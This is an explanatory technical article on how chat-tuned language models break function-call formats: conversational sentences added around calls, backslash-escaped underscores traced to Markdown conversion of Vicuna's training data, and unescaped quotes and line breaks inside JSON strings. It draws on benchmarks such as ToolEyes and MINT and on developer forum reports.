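# How chat-tuned language models break function-call formats: added conversation, escaped characters and malformed inputs

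## How a chat model's text becomes a function call

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot itself look up the weather, query a database or run a program. To use a tool, it writes a function call (or tool call), which is text that names the tool and gives its arguments in a form that a program can read. That program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues writing.

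This only works if the text has the right form, and chat-tuned models, which developers have trained further on conversations, often get the form wrong. They add a sentence for the user after the arguments, put backslashes into a tool's name, leave out a keyword, or write arguments that no program can parse. These are format failures, meaning that the parser (the program that finds the call in the text) rejects the output or the output doesn't match the schema (the declared names, types and required fields of the arguments). A valid call that fetches the weather for the wrong city is a mistake but not a format failure.

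*ToolEyes* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured failures to follow the function-call format in two families of chat models from 2023, LLaMA-2-chat and Vicuna-1.5. The benchmark has 568 working tools and 382 requests, and it scores how well a model follows the format separately from its choice of tool.

### One call, from request to result

Suppose a user asks for the temperature in Paris. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to the company's Transformers library for running language models, defines a tool for this purpose, `get_current_temperature`, with the arguments `location` and `unit`. Here is a correct call to it in the ReAct format, a text layout in which each turn has a Thought, an Action (the tool's name) and an Action Input (its arguments):

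```
Thought: I need the current temperature in Paris.
Action: get_current_temperature
Action Input: {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}
```

Seven things have to go right between the user's question and the tool's answer.

1. Prompt. The program describes the available tools in the text that the model will read. Hugging Face's library builds the description from the function's name, its arguments and their types, and a comment explaining them; the code inside the function never reaches the model. A missing description, or one in a layout the model never met in training, puts every later stage at risk.
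2. Generation. The model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Unless the developer adds some constraint, nothing blocks a token that breaks the layout. Extra sentences and stray backslashes enter here, though no software has noticed them yet.
3. Extraction. The parser searches the reply for the call. In the ReAct format it looks for the labels "Action:" and "Action Input:", and if one of them is missing there is nothing to extract.
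4. Argument parsing. A program turns the action input from a string of characters into data. A missing bracket or quotation mark stops it.
5. Name lookup. The program looks for `get_current_temperature` among its tools, and for `location` and `unit` among that tool's arguments. The match has to be exact, so `get\_current\_temperature` finds nothing.
6. Schema check. The program compares the arguments with the schema. `{"location": "Paris, France"}` parses perfectly well and still fails here, because the function also needs a unit.
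7. Execution. The tool runs and returns, say, 22. The program appends that to the conversation, and the model writes an answer for the user. A tool can of course fail at this point too (a server times out), but by then the format has done its job.

An error often appears at a later stage than the one that caused it. For example, the ReAct parser in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, treats everything between "Action:" and "Action Input:" as the tool's name and everything after "Action Input:" as the arguments. It ignores any text before "Action:", so a sentence like "Sure, I can help with that!" is harmless at the start of the reply. Between the two labels, the same sentence becomes part of the tool's name and the lookup fails. At the end of the reply, it becomes part of the arguments, and a program that requires valid JSON there will reject them.

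Other parsers apply different rules. LangChain's parser doesn't require a Thought, but it rejects a reply that contains both a final answer and a call. Ye and colleagues list Thought among the required keywords and also count redundant sentences as a fault when they prevent extraction of the tool and its parameters. What counts as a format failure therefore depends on the parser, so failure rates from different test set-ups are hard to compare.

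A rejected reply doesn't always end the task. LangChain's parser can send the model an error that names the missing label. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming agent that writes a thought and a shell-style command at each step, without JSON. The system answers each malformed reply with an error message and a request to try again, until it receives a valid one. Retries take time and computation, though, and they don't help a model that repeats the same mistake. Ye and colleagues capped each request at nine turns, so a model that kept breaking the format could run out of turns before any call reached a tool.

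### The JSON needed to follow the failures

The action input in the Paris example is JSON, a text format for structured data. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines an object as a pair of curly brackets around name/value pairs, with a colon after each name and a comma between pairs. Names are strings, and strings must be in double quotation marks. JSON doesn't allow single quotation marks around strings, a comma after the last pair, or `True` with a capital letter, all of which programmers write out of habit in other languages. Only whitespace may come before or after the whole value, so an object followed by a friendly sentence is not valid JSON.

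The prompt that Ye and colleagues used asks for "a dict similar to {parameter_1: value_1, parameter_2: value_2}". A strict JSON parser would reject this format because the names have no quotation marks around them. The correct calls that they print do include them.

Backslashes need more care. Inside a JSON string a backslash begins an escape, a short code for a character that is awkward to write directly. The standard permits these and no others:

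| Escape | Character |
|---|---|
| `\"` | quotation mark |
| `\\` | backslash |
| `\/` | forward slash |
| `\b`, `\f` | backspace, form feed |
| `\n`, `\r`, `\t` | line feed, carriage return, tab |
| `\u` and four hexadecimal digits | the character with that code |

A string must escape quotation marks, backslashes and control characters, and line breaks belong to the last group. A model that passes ten lines of program code as an argument therefore has to write `\n` for every line break and `\"` for every quotation mark in the code. The underscore needs no escape, and `\_` is not on the list. (`\u005F` is, and it means an underscore, but it would be an odd way to write one.)

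Parsers differ in how they handle `{"api\_key": "abc"}`. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a parallel specification of the same format, tells conforming programs not to accept text that breaks the grammar, while Bray allows parsers to accept forms that are not JSON. A strict parser rejects the text at stage 4. A lenient parser that keeps the backslash passes the arguments on, but the call fails at stage 5 because the tool has no argument named `api\_key`. A lenient parser that drops the backslash recovers the right name, and the call goes through. The "Action:" line is plain text, not JSON, so a backslash there becomes part of the tool's name and the exact match fails.

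### Plain-text calls and trained calls

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between reasoning in words and acting on its surroundings. They put worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without changing its weights. Six examples were for HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and three were for Fever, a set of claims to verify. Each example was a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations (the results of the actions), and the model continued the pattern. In this original format, the actions were short strings such as `search[entity]` and `finish[answer]`, not JSON.

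This was harder for smaller models. When Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct did worst of the four methods they compared on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning on 3,000 example trajectories, it did best. They attributed the difference to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from examples in the prompt, but did not consider the format as a separate cause.

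Libraries later replaced the square brackets with labelled lines. The prompt in LangChain's *create_react_agent* uses the three labels from the Paris example and adds a fourth, "Observation:", for the tool's result. By default the software stops generation when that label appears, because the model could otherwise invent a temperature and continue from it.

In all of these set-ups the labels are ordinary words, and only the prompt indicates to the model that a program will read them. Ye and colleagues included five worked examples in the prompts for LLaMA-2-chat and Vicuna-1.5 because neither model had been trained on this kind of tool data. They gave the other models in their test no examples.

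Today developers more often train the function-call format into the model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that all such models, chat-tuned or not, continue a sequence of tokens. A chat template therefore turns a conversation, stored as a list of messages, into the exact text the model was trained to read, often with control tokens that mark where each speaker begins and ends. Templates differ between models, even between two models fine-tuned from the same base. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong control tokens would make performance drastically worse.

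If a model supports function calling, the template also inserts the tool schemas, and the model has learned the template's call format in training. For the Paris question, the model in Hugging Face's guide writes an opening tag, a JSON object with the tool's name and arguments, and a closing tag. The tags are used only for calls, so the parser can use them to separate the call from the conversation. This makes extraction easier, but the other stages remain, and a fault in the template can look just like a fault in the model.

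Chat models have no common standard format for function calls. Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified* describes providers that differ even on how to declare a tool, with some expecting JSON schemas and others expecting Python function headers. Google's Gemma 4 models write calls in their own syntax instead of JSON. Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4*, the French version of a developer guide, shows calls enclosed in special tokens, with unquoted argument names and another special token in place of the quotation marks around strings. JSON's escape rules don't apply to this syntax.

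LangChain's documentation now describes its ReAct function as older and poorly suited to production use. Conversational habits are still easier to observe in the plain-text format, because the model's prose reaches the parser with little processing in between.

### Base models, chat training and the two families

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Developers train it further to make it a chat model, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes this process for Meta's models in unusual detail.

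Their base models, trained on 2 trillion tokens, came first. Next came supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Touvron and colleagues collected 27,540 examples, in which annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer. Training still consisted of predicting the next token, but only the tokens of the answer counted towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

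loss = − Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the answer

The model thus learns what a reply looks like, from its first word to the point where it stops.

The third step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from the model and chose the better one, judging by helpfulness or by safety. Meta gathered more than a million such comparisons. From these, Touvron and colleagues trained reward models, which give a response y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y). The basic loss for one comparison is

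loss = − log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one. The chat model then trained towards high scores, partly by sampling several answers to each prompt and fine-tuning on the best. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, did its own sampling for that step, and the smaller ones learned from its selected answers. The reader whose preferences count throughout is a person, not a parser.

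Touvron and colleagues released LLaMA-2-chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They never annotated any tool use, but found that the model could use tools. They show it using a sequence of tools without examples. With a calculator, it scored 67.1 on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, while Toolformer, an earlier model trained specifically to call tools, scored 40.4. A general inability to use tools therefore does not explain the model's format failures.

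Vicuna-1.5 started from the same Llama 2 base models but had no RLHF stage. The *Vicuna Model Card* from LMSYS, the research group that made it, describes supervised fine-tuning on around 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people shared their exchanges with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's developers had tuned it heavily towards human preferences, so Vicuna picked up some of the same habits by imitating it. For the first version of the model, LMSYS's *Vicuna* also mentions converting the web pages back into Markdown, a plain-text formatting notation in which a backslash before an underscore is normal.

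Nobody would pick either family for a tool-using product in 2026, but both are still useful to study because Meta released the base models too, so anyone can compare a base model with its chat-tuned version and see what the chat training changed. Ye and colleagues did not test the base models, but they did test a third model, ToolLLaMA-2-7B, which was fine-tuned on about 126,000 examples of tool use. It shares a base with LLaMA-2-chat-7B and Vicuna-1.5-7B, and each of the three had a different kind of further training. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the amount of training data also differed, and ToolLLaMA had no worked examples in its prompt while the two chat models had five.

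## Conversational sentences added around the call

In four of the five chat models that Ye and colleagues tested, superfluous sentences were a more common format error than missing keywords. These sentences are conversational filler, addressed to a person, that the model adds before, inside or after a call.

### Where the sentences fall

LLaMA-2-chat-13B began one reply in ToolEyes with "Sure! I can help you with that." This didn't break the format because the sentence came after the "Thought:" label, where ReAct expects prose. If the whole reply has to be JSON, a similar opening makes it invalid. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) calls this a "Redundant Information Error". Its example opens with "Based on the query, I will make a function call", but the correct output is a JSON list containing only the call.

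Models can also add explanation around the call. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that should move to the position (20, 30). The right output is a single line of code, `robot.move_to(20, 30)`. The faulty output has four lines: "You can create a robot with", a line of code, "and move it to the target location by", and then the correct call. A person could follow this easily, but a Python interpreter stops at the first line with a syntax error, so the robot doesn't move.

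In ToolEyes the trouble came mostly at the end of the reply. The user in the LLaMA-2-chat-13B example wanted games similar to Minecraft, and after its harmless opening the model finished like this:

```
Action: games_related_searches
Action Input: {"q": "Minecraft"}Please provide the result.
```

The object `{"q": "Minecraft"}` is correct and ends after 18 characters. A strict JSON parser allows only whitespace after it, but the nineteenth character is a capital P. Python's `json.loads` therefore raises an error ("Extra data: line 1 column 19") and returns nothing. The program never gets the search term, so the tool doesn't run, even though the line above names the correct tool.

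LLaMA-2-chat-70B also added a conversational sentence to a longer call. Asked to compare search interest in coffee and milk in Canada, it filled in nine arguments and then added "Please provide your answer in the format above."

Ye and colleagues attribute these endings to training on conversations, which makes the models' output resemble everyday dialogue. This explanation fits "Sure! I can help you with that" better than it fits the coffee-and-milk sentence, which resembles an instruction from a prompt, as if the model had started writing the user's turn. The ReAct layout may contribute, since no label marks the end of the arguments and they end only when the model stops writing.

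### The ToolEyes test and its counts

ToolEyes uses working tools in 41 categories, including web search, stock prices, recipes and file handling. Ye and colleagues left out tools that cost more than $0.50 a call, failed unpredictably or returned more than 4,096 tokens. People with relevant professional experience read the documentation and wrote requests such as "What is the distance between Bangkok and Phitsanulok?" The requests fall into seven scenarios, including generating text, interpreting data, operating applications and answering questions about finance. There is no fixed sequence of correct calls because different sequences can produce the same result.

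Ten models took the test:

| Group | Models | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Open chat models | LLaMA-2-chat (7B, 13B, 70B), Vicuna-1.5 (7B, 13B) | five |
| Models trained on tool use | ToolLLaMA-2-7B (versions 1 and 2) | none |
| OpenAI's closed models | text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 | none |

All of them had to use the ReAct format. Fixed rules were used to check whether a turn followed it, while GPT-4 graded less clear-cut qualities such as the logic of the thoughts.

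The worked examples gave the open chat models an advantage. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored about the same overall as Vicuna-1.5-7B did with five. When Ye and colleagues also gave text-davinci-003 five examples, it scored 15 points higher than Vicuna. The chat models therefore added conversational filler despite having more guidance than the other models.

The counts below come from a bar chart, taking the bars in order of model size within each family. Each model handled 382 requests with a limit of nine turns per request, or at most 3,438 turns, so dividing a count by 3,438 gives the lowest possible share of turns that contained a redundant sentence.

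| Model | Turns with redundant sentences | Smallest possible share of all turns |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | 1,081 | 31% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | 1,885 | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-70B | 2,004 | 58% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 280 | 8% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 1,660 | 48% |

The real share is higher for any model that averaged fewer than nine turns. LLaMA-2-chat-7B averaged 7.0, so its share is about 40%. In both families the larger models added more sentences, and Vicuna's count rose almost sixfold between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The chart covers only these five models, so it can't show how much of the filler came from chat training.

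Ye and colleagues also report that LLaMA-2-chat-70B failed completely on 91% of the test data, or about 348 of the 382 requests. Its overall score was the lowest of the ten models. This habit is especially damaging in ToolEyes because the model must give even its final answer as a call, in the arguments of a tool named `finish`. A model that adds a sentence after every set of arguments can therefore never deliver an answer.

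The chart shows 2,004 faulty turns. If the model had broken the format nine times in a row on every failed request, there would be more than 3,100, so some of those requests must have ended early or included turns that passed the format check. It isn't clear which, because Ye and colleagues don't define a complete failure.

The 91% failure rate depends on the parser as well as the model. A parser that read one JSON object and stopped at its closing bracket would have accepted both the Minecraft call and the coffee-and-milk call. Ye and colleagues didn't repeat the test with such a parser. The failure rate would probably have been much lower, because LLaMA-2-chat-70B left out a keyword in only one turn, so nearly every turn contained a call that the parser could find. Some of those calls would still have failed later because they had the wrong tool or the wrong arguments.

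Benchmark designers still disagree about how strictly to treat added text. *Live API-Bench* (2025), which tests multi-step calls to more than 2,500 live services, treats text before the JSON as a common formatting error and uses a parser that can handle it. A reply that opens with "Based on the query, I will make a function call" can therefore pass there, but *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* counts the same opening as an error.

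### Prose from models without chat training

If these sentences came only from conversational training, models without it should write clean calls. Xu and colleagues at SambaNova published an error breakdown that can be used to check this. It comes from ToolBench, their set of eight tool-use tasks, and covers 100 requests to OpenWeather, an online weather service. For each request, the model had to write a `curl` command, which sends a web request from the command line. There were nine kinds of call, with two or three required parameters and up to three optional ones. The models received documentation but no worked examples.

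| Outcome, as a share of 100 requests | GPT-4 | LLaMA-30B | StarCoder | CodeGen-16B-mono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable output | 5% | 7% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong API function | 0% | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Wrong arguments | 14% | 32% | 23% | 63% |
| All failures | 19% | 61% | 68% | 93% |

None of the three open models was chat-tuned. LLaMA-30B, which predates Llama 2, is a base model, while StarCoder and CodeGen-16B-mono were trained further on program code. Yet StarCoder had the highest rate of non-executable output, and Xu and colleagues describe wordiness around the call as a typical problem in this category. Models can therefore add prose around a call without chat training. A likely reason is that web tutorials and documentation mix code with explanation, and a model trained to continue text will sometimes do the same.

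The 23% includes both prose and other output that won't run, and Xu and colleagues don't give a separate figure for prose. Their checker runs the first line that begins with "curl" and ignores the others, so prose causes a failure only if it shares the line with the command or replaces it. StarCoder may therefore have written explanations above or below the command far more often than the table suggests. Xu and colleagues counted every reply that wouldn't run as non-executable, even if it had other faults, so the other categories don't include any of these cases.

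Every command CodeGen produced ran, but 93 of the 100 requests still failed, so a clean format doesn't guarantee success. GPT-4, the only chat-tuned model of the four, produced less non-executable output than LLaMA or StarCoder, but it was also by far the strongest model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of chat training.

Comparing models that share a base is more informative. Xu and colleagues tested several such pairs on the same weather task, this time with three worked examples in the prompt. For the conversational models, they also added speaker labels to match the training data.

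| Base model | Success | Version tuned on instructions or conversation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 53% | Dolly-v2-12B | 0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 55% | GPT-NeoXT-Chat-Base-20B | 43% |
| LLaMA-13B | 70% | LLaMA-13B-Alpaca | 62% |
| StableLM-7B | 22% | StableLM-tuned-7B | 23% |
| StableLM-3B | 6% | StableLM-tuned-3B | 14% |

Three of the tuned models did worse than their bases, with Dolly far worse, while one StableLM model did slightly better and the other clearly better. These are overall success rates, which also count wrong functions and wrong arguments as failures, so they don't show how much of Dolly's drop came from filler. Xu and colleagues conclude only that instruction tuning on conventional language tasks brought no significant improvement. Their results are compatible with chat training making filler worse in some models, as Ye and colleagues believe, but chat training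 can't be the only cause.

### Calls in written and spoken replies

Many current interfaces avoid the problem by returning prose and calls in separate fields, usually named `content` and `tool_calls`. The developer's program runs the calls without searching the text, so a sentence like "Let me check that for you" is harmless, and the developer can show it to the user or discard it.

This works only if the call ends up in its own field. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for running engineering simulations, reports that models in the Qwen 2.5-Coder family write their calls as JSON text in `content`. The system's LangChain component doesn't find them because it looks in `tool_calls`. Llama 4 Scout uses the right field without any help. For the Qwen models, the system has to search the text for calls, so added sentences become a problem again. It first tries to parse the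 entire `content` field as JSON, which fails if the model adds even one sentence. It then needs other methods, such as extracting the first block in curly brackets.

Added sentences are a bigger problem in spoken replies, because software can't take back what the user has already heard. In *LLM emits function calls as inline markup in natural language response*, a post on the support forum of Groq, a company that hosts open models, Patrick describes a voice agent built on Llama 3.3 70B. The model sometimes wrote "Let me check that for you." followed in the same text by a tag containing the function's name and arguments. The voice system turns text into speech as it arrives, so the sentence was spoken before the tool had run, and the developer couldn't separate the call cleanly without writing a custom parser.

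Patrick asked for a way to get calls only through the structured channel, with no text mixed in. Many applications don't need to exclude text entirely. On the phone, a short "Let me check" can fill the silence while a tool runs, as long as the call is sent separately and the sentence doesn't presume the result. Saying "Your appointment is at three" before the calendar lookup returns would be a problem in any interface. The post describes one developer's experience with one model on one host. A reply on the forum asked for a reproducible example, and the exchange then moved to private messages, so it is unclear from the public thread whether the model or Groq's software was at fault.

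How often current models add filler is harder to establish, because much of the recent evidence consists of precautions, which show that developers expect filler but don't measure how often it occurs. *FlowMind* (2026), a system that turns a model's reasoning into structured workflows, includes a retry prompt for replies that don't parse as JSON. The prompt lists extra text first among the causes and instructs the model to put nothing before or after the object.

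*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes experiments in which models make choices and explain them in JSON. It reports no parsing failures with Llama 4 in its main experiments, but the script deletes everything outside the outermost curly brackets before parsing each reply. The lack of failures therefore doesn't show that the model added no conversation around the JSON. If it had written "Please provide the result." after every object, the script would have removed the sentence and parsing would still have succeeded.

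Instead of giving prose a separate field, a system can have the model put its commands in a marked block. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine recent models this way on 224 office tasks, such as organising files and scheduling meetings. Its prompt, adapted from ReAct, asks the model to reason in ordinary text and then write its commands in a marked block of Bash, a command-line language. The program extracts and runs only that block, so a friendly sentence after it never reaches the command line. The models still failed often, scoring from 38.0 to 88.1 out of 100 without documentation. The paper groups the errors under wrong endpoints, wrong parameters, execution errors, hallucination, faulty reasoning and unfinished work, with no category for superfluous sentences.

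## Escaped characters in names, arguments and code

A marked block keeps added sentences away from the program that runs the commands, but it doesn't fix errors inside a command. Vicuna-1.5, for example, often wrote a backslash before underscores, which are common in the names of tools, arguments and variables.

### One backslash in three places

In one ToolEyes example, Vicuna-1.5-7B had to show threads from a board on 4chan, an online forum. The model chose a suitable tool and filled in the board correctly:

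```
Action: get\_threads\_with\_preview
Action Input: {"board": "b"}
```

The tool's real name is `get_threads_with_preview`, so the name lookup fails. Ye and colleagues list this as a tool hallucination. That label usually means a model has made up a tool, but here the model misspelt a real tool's name.

Vicuna-1.5-13B wrote `"api\_key"` as the name of an argument in a request about basketball games. Python's `json.loads` rejects this illegal escape. A program that reads the arguments as a Python dictionary keeps the backslash and gets the wrong name, while a parser for JSON5, a more relaxed variant of JSON, drops the backslash. Ye and colleagues class this example as a parameter hallucination, which suggests that their parser kept the backslash, because a strict parser would have produced no parameters to check.

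The backslash does the most damage in program code. Outside a string, a backslash in Python means the statement continues on the next line, so only a line break may follow it. Vicuna-1.5-13B began a function with `def check\_subset\_list(list1, list2):` and got the error "unexpected character after line continuation character". Python checks the syntax of a whole block before running any of it, so the correct lines didn't run either. The error also confirms that the backslashes were in the model's output and weren't added when someone copied the transcript.

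### How often Vicuna escaped underscores

The Python example comes from MINT, a benchmark that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built to test models over several turns. They started with 29,307 problems from eight existing datasets, removed those that GPT-3.5-turbo could finish within two turns, and sampled 586 of the rest. The sample contains 316 reasoning problems, 136 programming problems and 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation in which an agent moves around and handles objects.

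The test covered twenty models. On each turn, a model could write Python between a pair of "execute" tags, for an interpreter to run, or propose an answer between "solution" tags. It could take at most five turns and propose at most two answers. The tools were Python functions, such as `wikipedia_search` for the reasoning problems and `take_from` for the household tasks, so a tool call was a line of code rather than a JSON object.

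Wang and colleagues then counted the tasks in which each model wrote an escaped underscore. (Their text describes the unit as turns and their table as tasks, but every percentage matches a whole number of tasks, so tasks are almost certainly right.)

| Model | Reasoning | Household tasks | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 base (7B, 13B, 70B) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-chat (7B, 13B) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
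| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 30.38% (96 tasks) | 0.75% (1) | 11.03% (15) |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 38.61% (122) | 86.57% (116) | 90.44% (123) |
| Lemur-70B-chat | 2.22% (7) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.32% (1) | 0% | 0% |

In total, Vicuna-1.5-7B wrote an escaped underscore in 112 of the 586 tasks (19%) and Vicuna-1.5-13B in 361 (62%). None of the other models wrote any.

LLaMA-2-chat has the same base model as Vicuna and also had conversational training, yet it never wrote an escaped underscore. Conversational training in general therefore doesn't explain this fault, although it may explain the added sentences. The cause is more likely something specific to Vicuna's data.

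In the household tasks, an agent can't pick anything up without `take_from`, so both Vicuna models needed underscores all the time. Oddly, the 7B model escaped them in one task and the 13B model in 116. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the prompts included a worked example with correct function names, and perhaps the smaller model copied it more closely.

It is also hard to tell how much the backslashes lowered success rates. On the household tasks, the LLaMA-2-13B base model succeeded 50.0% of the time and Vicuna-1.5-13B only 8.2%. But LLaMA-2-13B-chat wrote no escaped underscores and still succeeded only 3.7% of the time, so chat-tuned models could fail these tasks for other reasons. On the programming problems, the two Vicuna models had the same success rate, 2.2%, although one escaped underscores in 11% of the problems and the other in 90%. A second run with the backslashes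 removed would have measured their effect, but Wang and colleagues didn't report one.

### Corrections that didn't work

In another condition of MINT, GPT-4 gave advice after each turn. With this advice, Vicuna-1.5-7B's success rate on the household tasks rose from 29.1% to 64.9%, while Vicuna-1.5-13B's fell from 8.2% to 5.2%.

A full transcript from Wang and colleagues suggests why. The prompt asked for the function `check_subset_list` and spelt the name correctly. Vicuna-1.5-13B wrote it with backslashes and got the syntax error. GPT-4's advice pointed out that the backslashes weren't needed. Vicuna's next reply contained an apology, a statement that it should remove the backslashes, and then `def check\_subset\_list` again. The same thing happened on the next two turns.

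With one turn remaining, the model proposed a solution instead. It put the code in a Markdown code block this time and wrote the name without backslashes.

In Markdown, an underscore can mark emphasis, so writers may put a backslash before a literal underscore in ordinary text. Inside a code block the backslash isn't needed and would appear as part of the code. MINT's "execute" tags are not Markdown code blocks, so a model that had learned to escape underscores everywhere except in code blocks would behave as Vicuna did here. This is only one transcript, but there is independent evidence about where Vicuna could have learned that rule.

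### Markdown conversion in the training data

ChatGPT writes Markdown, which its website displays as HTML. LMSYS converted ShareGPT's pages back to Markdown before training Vicuna on them. *FastChat*, LMSYS's description of the software behind Vicuna, mentions this conversion as a way to ensure data quality.

FastChat's *clean sharegpt* script introduced the escaping by passing every turn of a conversation through the Python library markdownify with its default settings. By default, *markdownify 1.2.2* turns `_` into `\_` in text (Tretter, 2025).

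Suppose ChatGPT had told a user to set `max_length` to 50, without marking the name as code. The website would have displayed the name unchanged, but the script would have saved it as `max\_length`. This is correct Markdown and renders without the backslash. But Vicuna was trained on the raw characters, so it learned to write the backslash, even though ChatGPT had probably never written one.

The developers had noticed part of the problem. In a copy of the script that includes their comments, *clean sharegpt*, one line removes HTML span tags "to make underscores work in code blocks". Websites often use spans to colour code, and the library may have stopped recognising the text inside them as code. With the spans removed, underscores in code blocks had no backslash, but those in ordinary text still received one. Vicuna's output in the transcript follows the same pattern.

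Tretter's documentation describes a release from November 2025, so it may not reflect how the library behaved when LMSYS released Vicuna-1.5 in August 2023. But the comment indicates that the library was escaping underscores at the time, since that line would otherwise have been unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues found the pattern in 14,110 of 94,145 ShareGPT conversations, or about 15%. They used a public copy of the data because LMSYS never released its own. Their count includes backslashes that are valid Markdown, so it isn't a count of errors.

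Fifteen per cent could be enough to cause a fault in 62% of tasks, because most conversations have no reason to contain an underscore. The share of underscores outside code blocks that had a backslash matters more, and with this script it would be nearly all of them.

Nobody seems to have trained Vicuna on the same conversations with and without the backslashes, which would be the direct test. The closest evidence is accidental and comes from a related model. In the Hugging Face discussion *Issue in dataset / Escapes every special character*, CyberTimon reported that an "uncensored" version of Wizard-Vicuna-13B escaped underscores in code every time, as in `from\_pretrained`, while the ordinary version never did. The publisher, Cognitive Computations, fixed an unspecified problem and retrained the model, and CyberTimon confirmed that the backslashes had gone. Since retraining removed them,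 the fault was in the model's weights and not in the software that displayed its replies.

### Why the larger model did worse

ToolEyes found the same difference between the two sizes of Vicuna. Ye and colleagues calculated two scores for turns that passed the paper's format check. The first is how often the tool and its arguments matched the documentation, with no required argument missing. The second is GPT-4's rating of how well the tool suited the thought the model had just written.

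| Score | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the documentation | 63.49% | 51.86% |
| Match with the stated thought | 89.32% | 93.14% |

The larger model was slightly better at choosing a tool and clearly worse at writing a call that matched the documentation. Ye and colleagues attribute the worse calls to the backslashes, but they don't count backslash errors separately, and invented or missing arguments would also lower the score for matching the documentation.

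They say the fault is worse in the 13B model because it had a larger training corpus. Their appendix contradicts this, since it describes a single set of about 125,000 conversations for the whole Vicuna-1.5 series. LMSYS gives the same figure and doesn't distinguish between model sizes either.

A better explanation may be that larger models memorise more of their fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues suggest this for the wrapper that CodeLLaMA-Instruct puts around its code, which also became more common with model size. It would fit the two Vicuna models, which were trained on the same conversations. But Lemur-70B-chat, which was also trained on ShareGPT and is more than five times the size of Vicuna-1.5-13B, wrote escaped underscores in only seven tasks. Its other training data may have made them less common. With only two sizes of Vicuna to compare, the question remains open.

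### The same fault in other models

ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese and English chat model, had a similar problem to Vicuna. In *about underscore character*, on the model's Hugging Face page, the user captainst reported that `a_b_c_d` came out as `a\b\_c\_d`, and sometimes as just `a\`. Someone replied that Markdown escaping was a possible reason. Removing the backslashes from the first output wouldn't restore the name, because an underscore is also missing.

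The evidence for Mistral's models is weaker. On the forum of LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models, Marko911__ posted a reply from a model running in Ollama, a program for running models locally. The reply contained the field name `card\_id` and the value `PLAY\_CARD`, and the backslashes broke the JSON parsing.

The post doesn't name the model, but another post by the same user runs `mistral`, so a Mistral model is a reasonable guess. The fault in the reply also isn't limited to field names, so a program that corrected only those would miss the backslash in `PLAY\_CARD`.

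Asterisks have the same problem, since they also mark emphasis in Markdown. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT API Function Calling String Escaping Escapades*, gives an example from a function call containing German text. The model wrote `Freund\*innen` instead of `Freund*innen`, a gender-inclusive word for friends. JSON has no `\*` escape, so the parser rejected the call. OpenAI's models presumably didn't learn this from LMSYS's converted files, but Markdown is common enough on the web that they could have learned it elsewhere.

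### Code and quotations inside JSON strings

Models also leave out escapes that JSON requires. In one call from the same OpenAI thread, the model quoted a German sentence inside a string without escaping the quotation marks. The string began `"Der Satz "Ingwer`, so the parser ended it at the quotation mark after "Satz" and hit an error at the letter I. *JSON responses and PlainText Responses (with JSON) doesn't have proper double quotations*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes the same fault.

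Line breaks inside JSON strings cause similar trouble. JSON requires them to be written as `\n`, and JavaScript's parser rejects replies that contain real line breaks instead. In 2024 LangChain accepted a fix for such replies, *Fix "Bad control character in string literal"* (Huaichen, 2024).

Program code contains all of these characters at once. Take one line of Python that prints a word and then a line break:

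```
print("Done.\n")
```

To pass it as an argument, the model has to write:

```
{"code": "print(\"Done.\\n\")"}
```

Both quotation marks now have a backslash, and the original backslash is doubled. If the model doesn't double it, the JSON is still valid and the argument is still a string, so the parser and the schema both accept the call. But the parser turns `\n` into a real line break inside the Python string, which causes a syntax error. This isn't a format failure by the definition used here, because nothing rejected the call, but the cause is the same.

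Each further layer of JSON doubles the backslashes. Many services return a call's arguments as a JSON string inside a larger JSON reply, so a raw log contains backslashes that the service added. Anyone counting the model's escape errors has to decode the outer layer first.

Aider, a coding assistant that runs in the terminal, avoided JSON for this reason. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* argues that a developer sending code to a colleague in a chat would put it in a Markdown code block, not a carefully escaped JSON object. The article reports that complicated formats made GPT models write worse code and follow the format less reliably.

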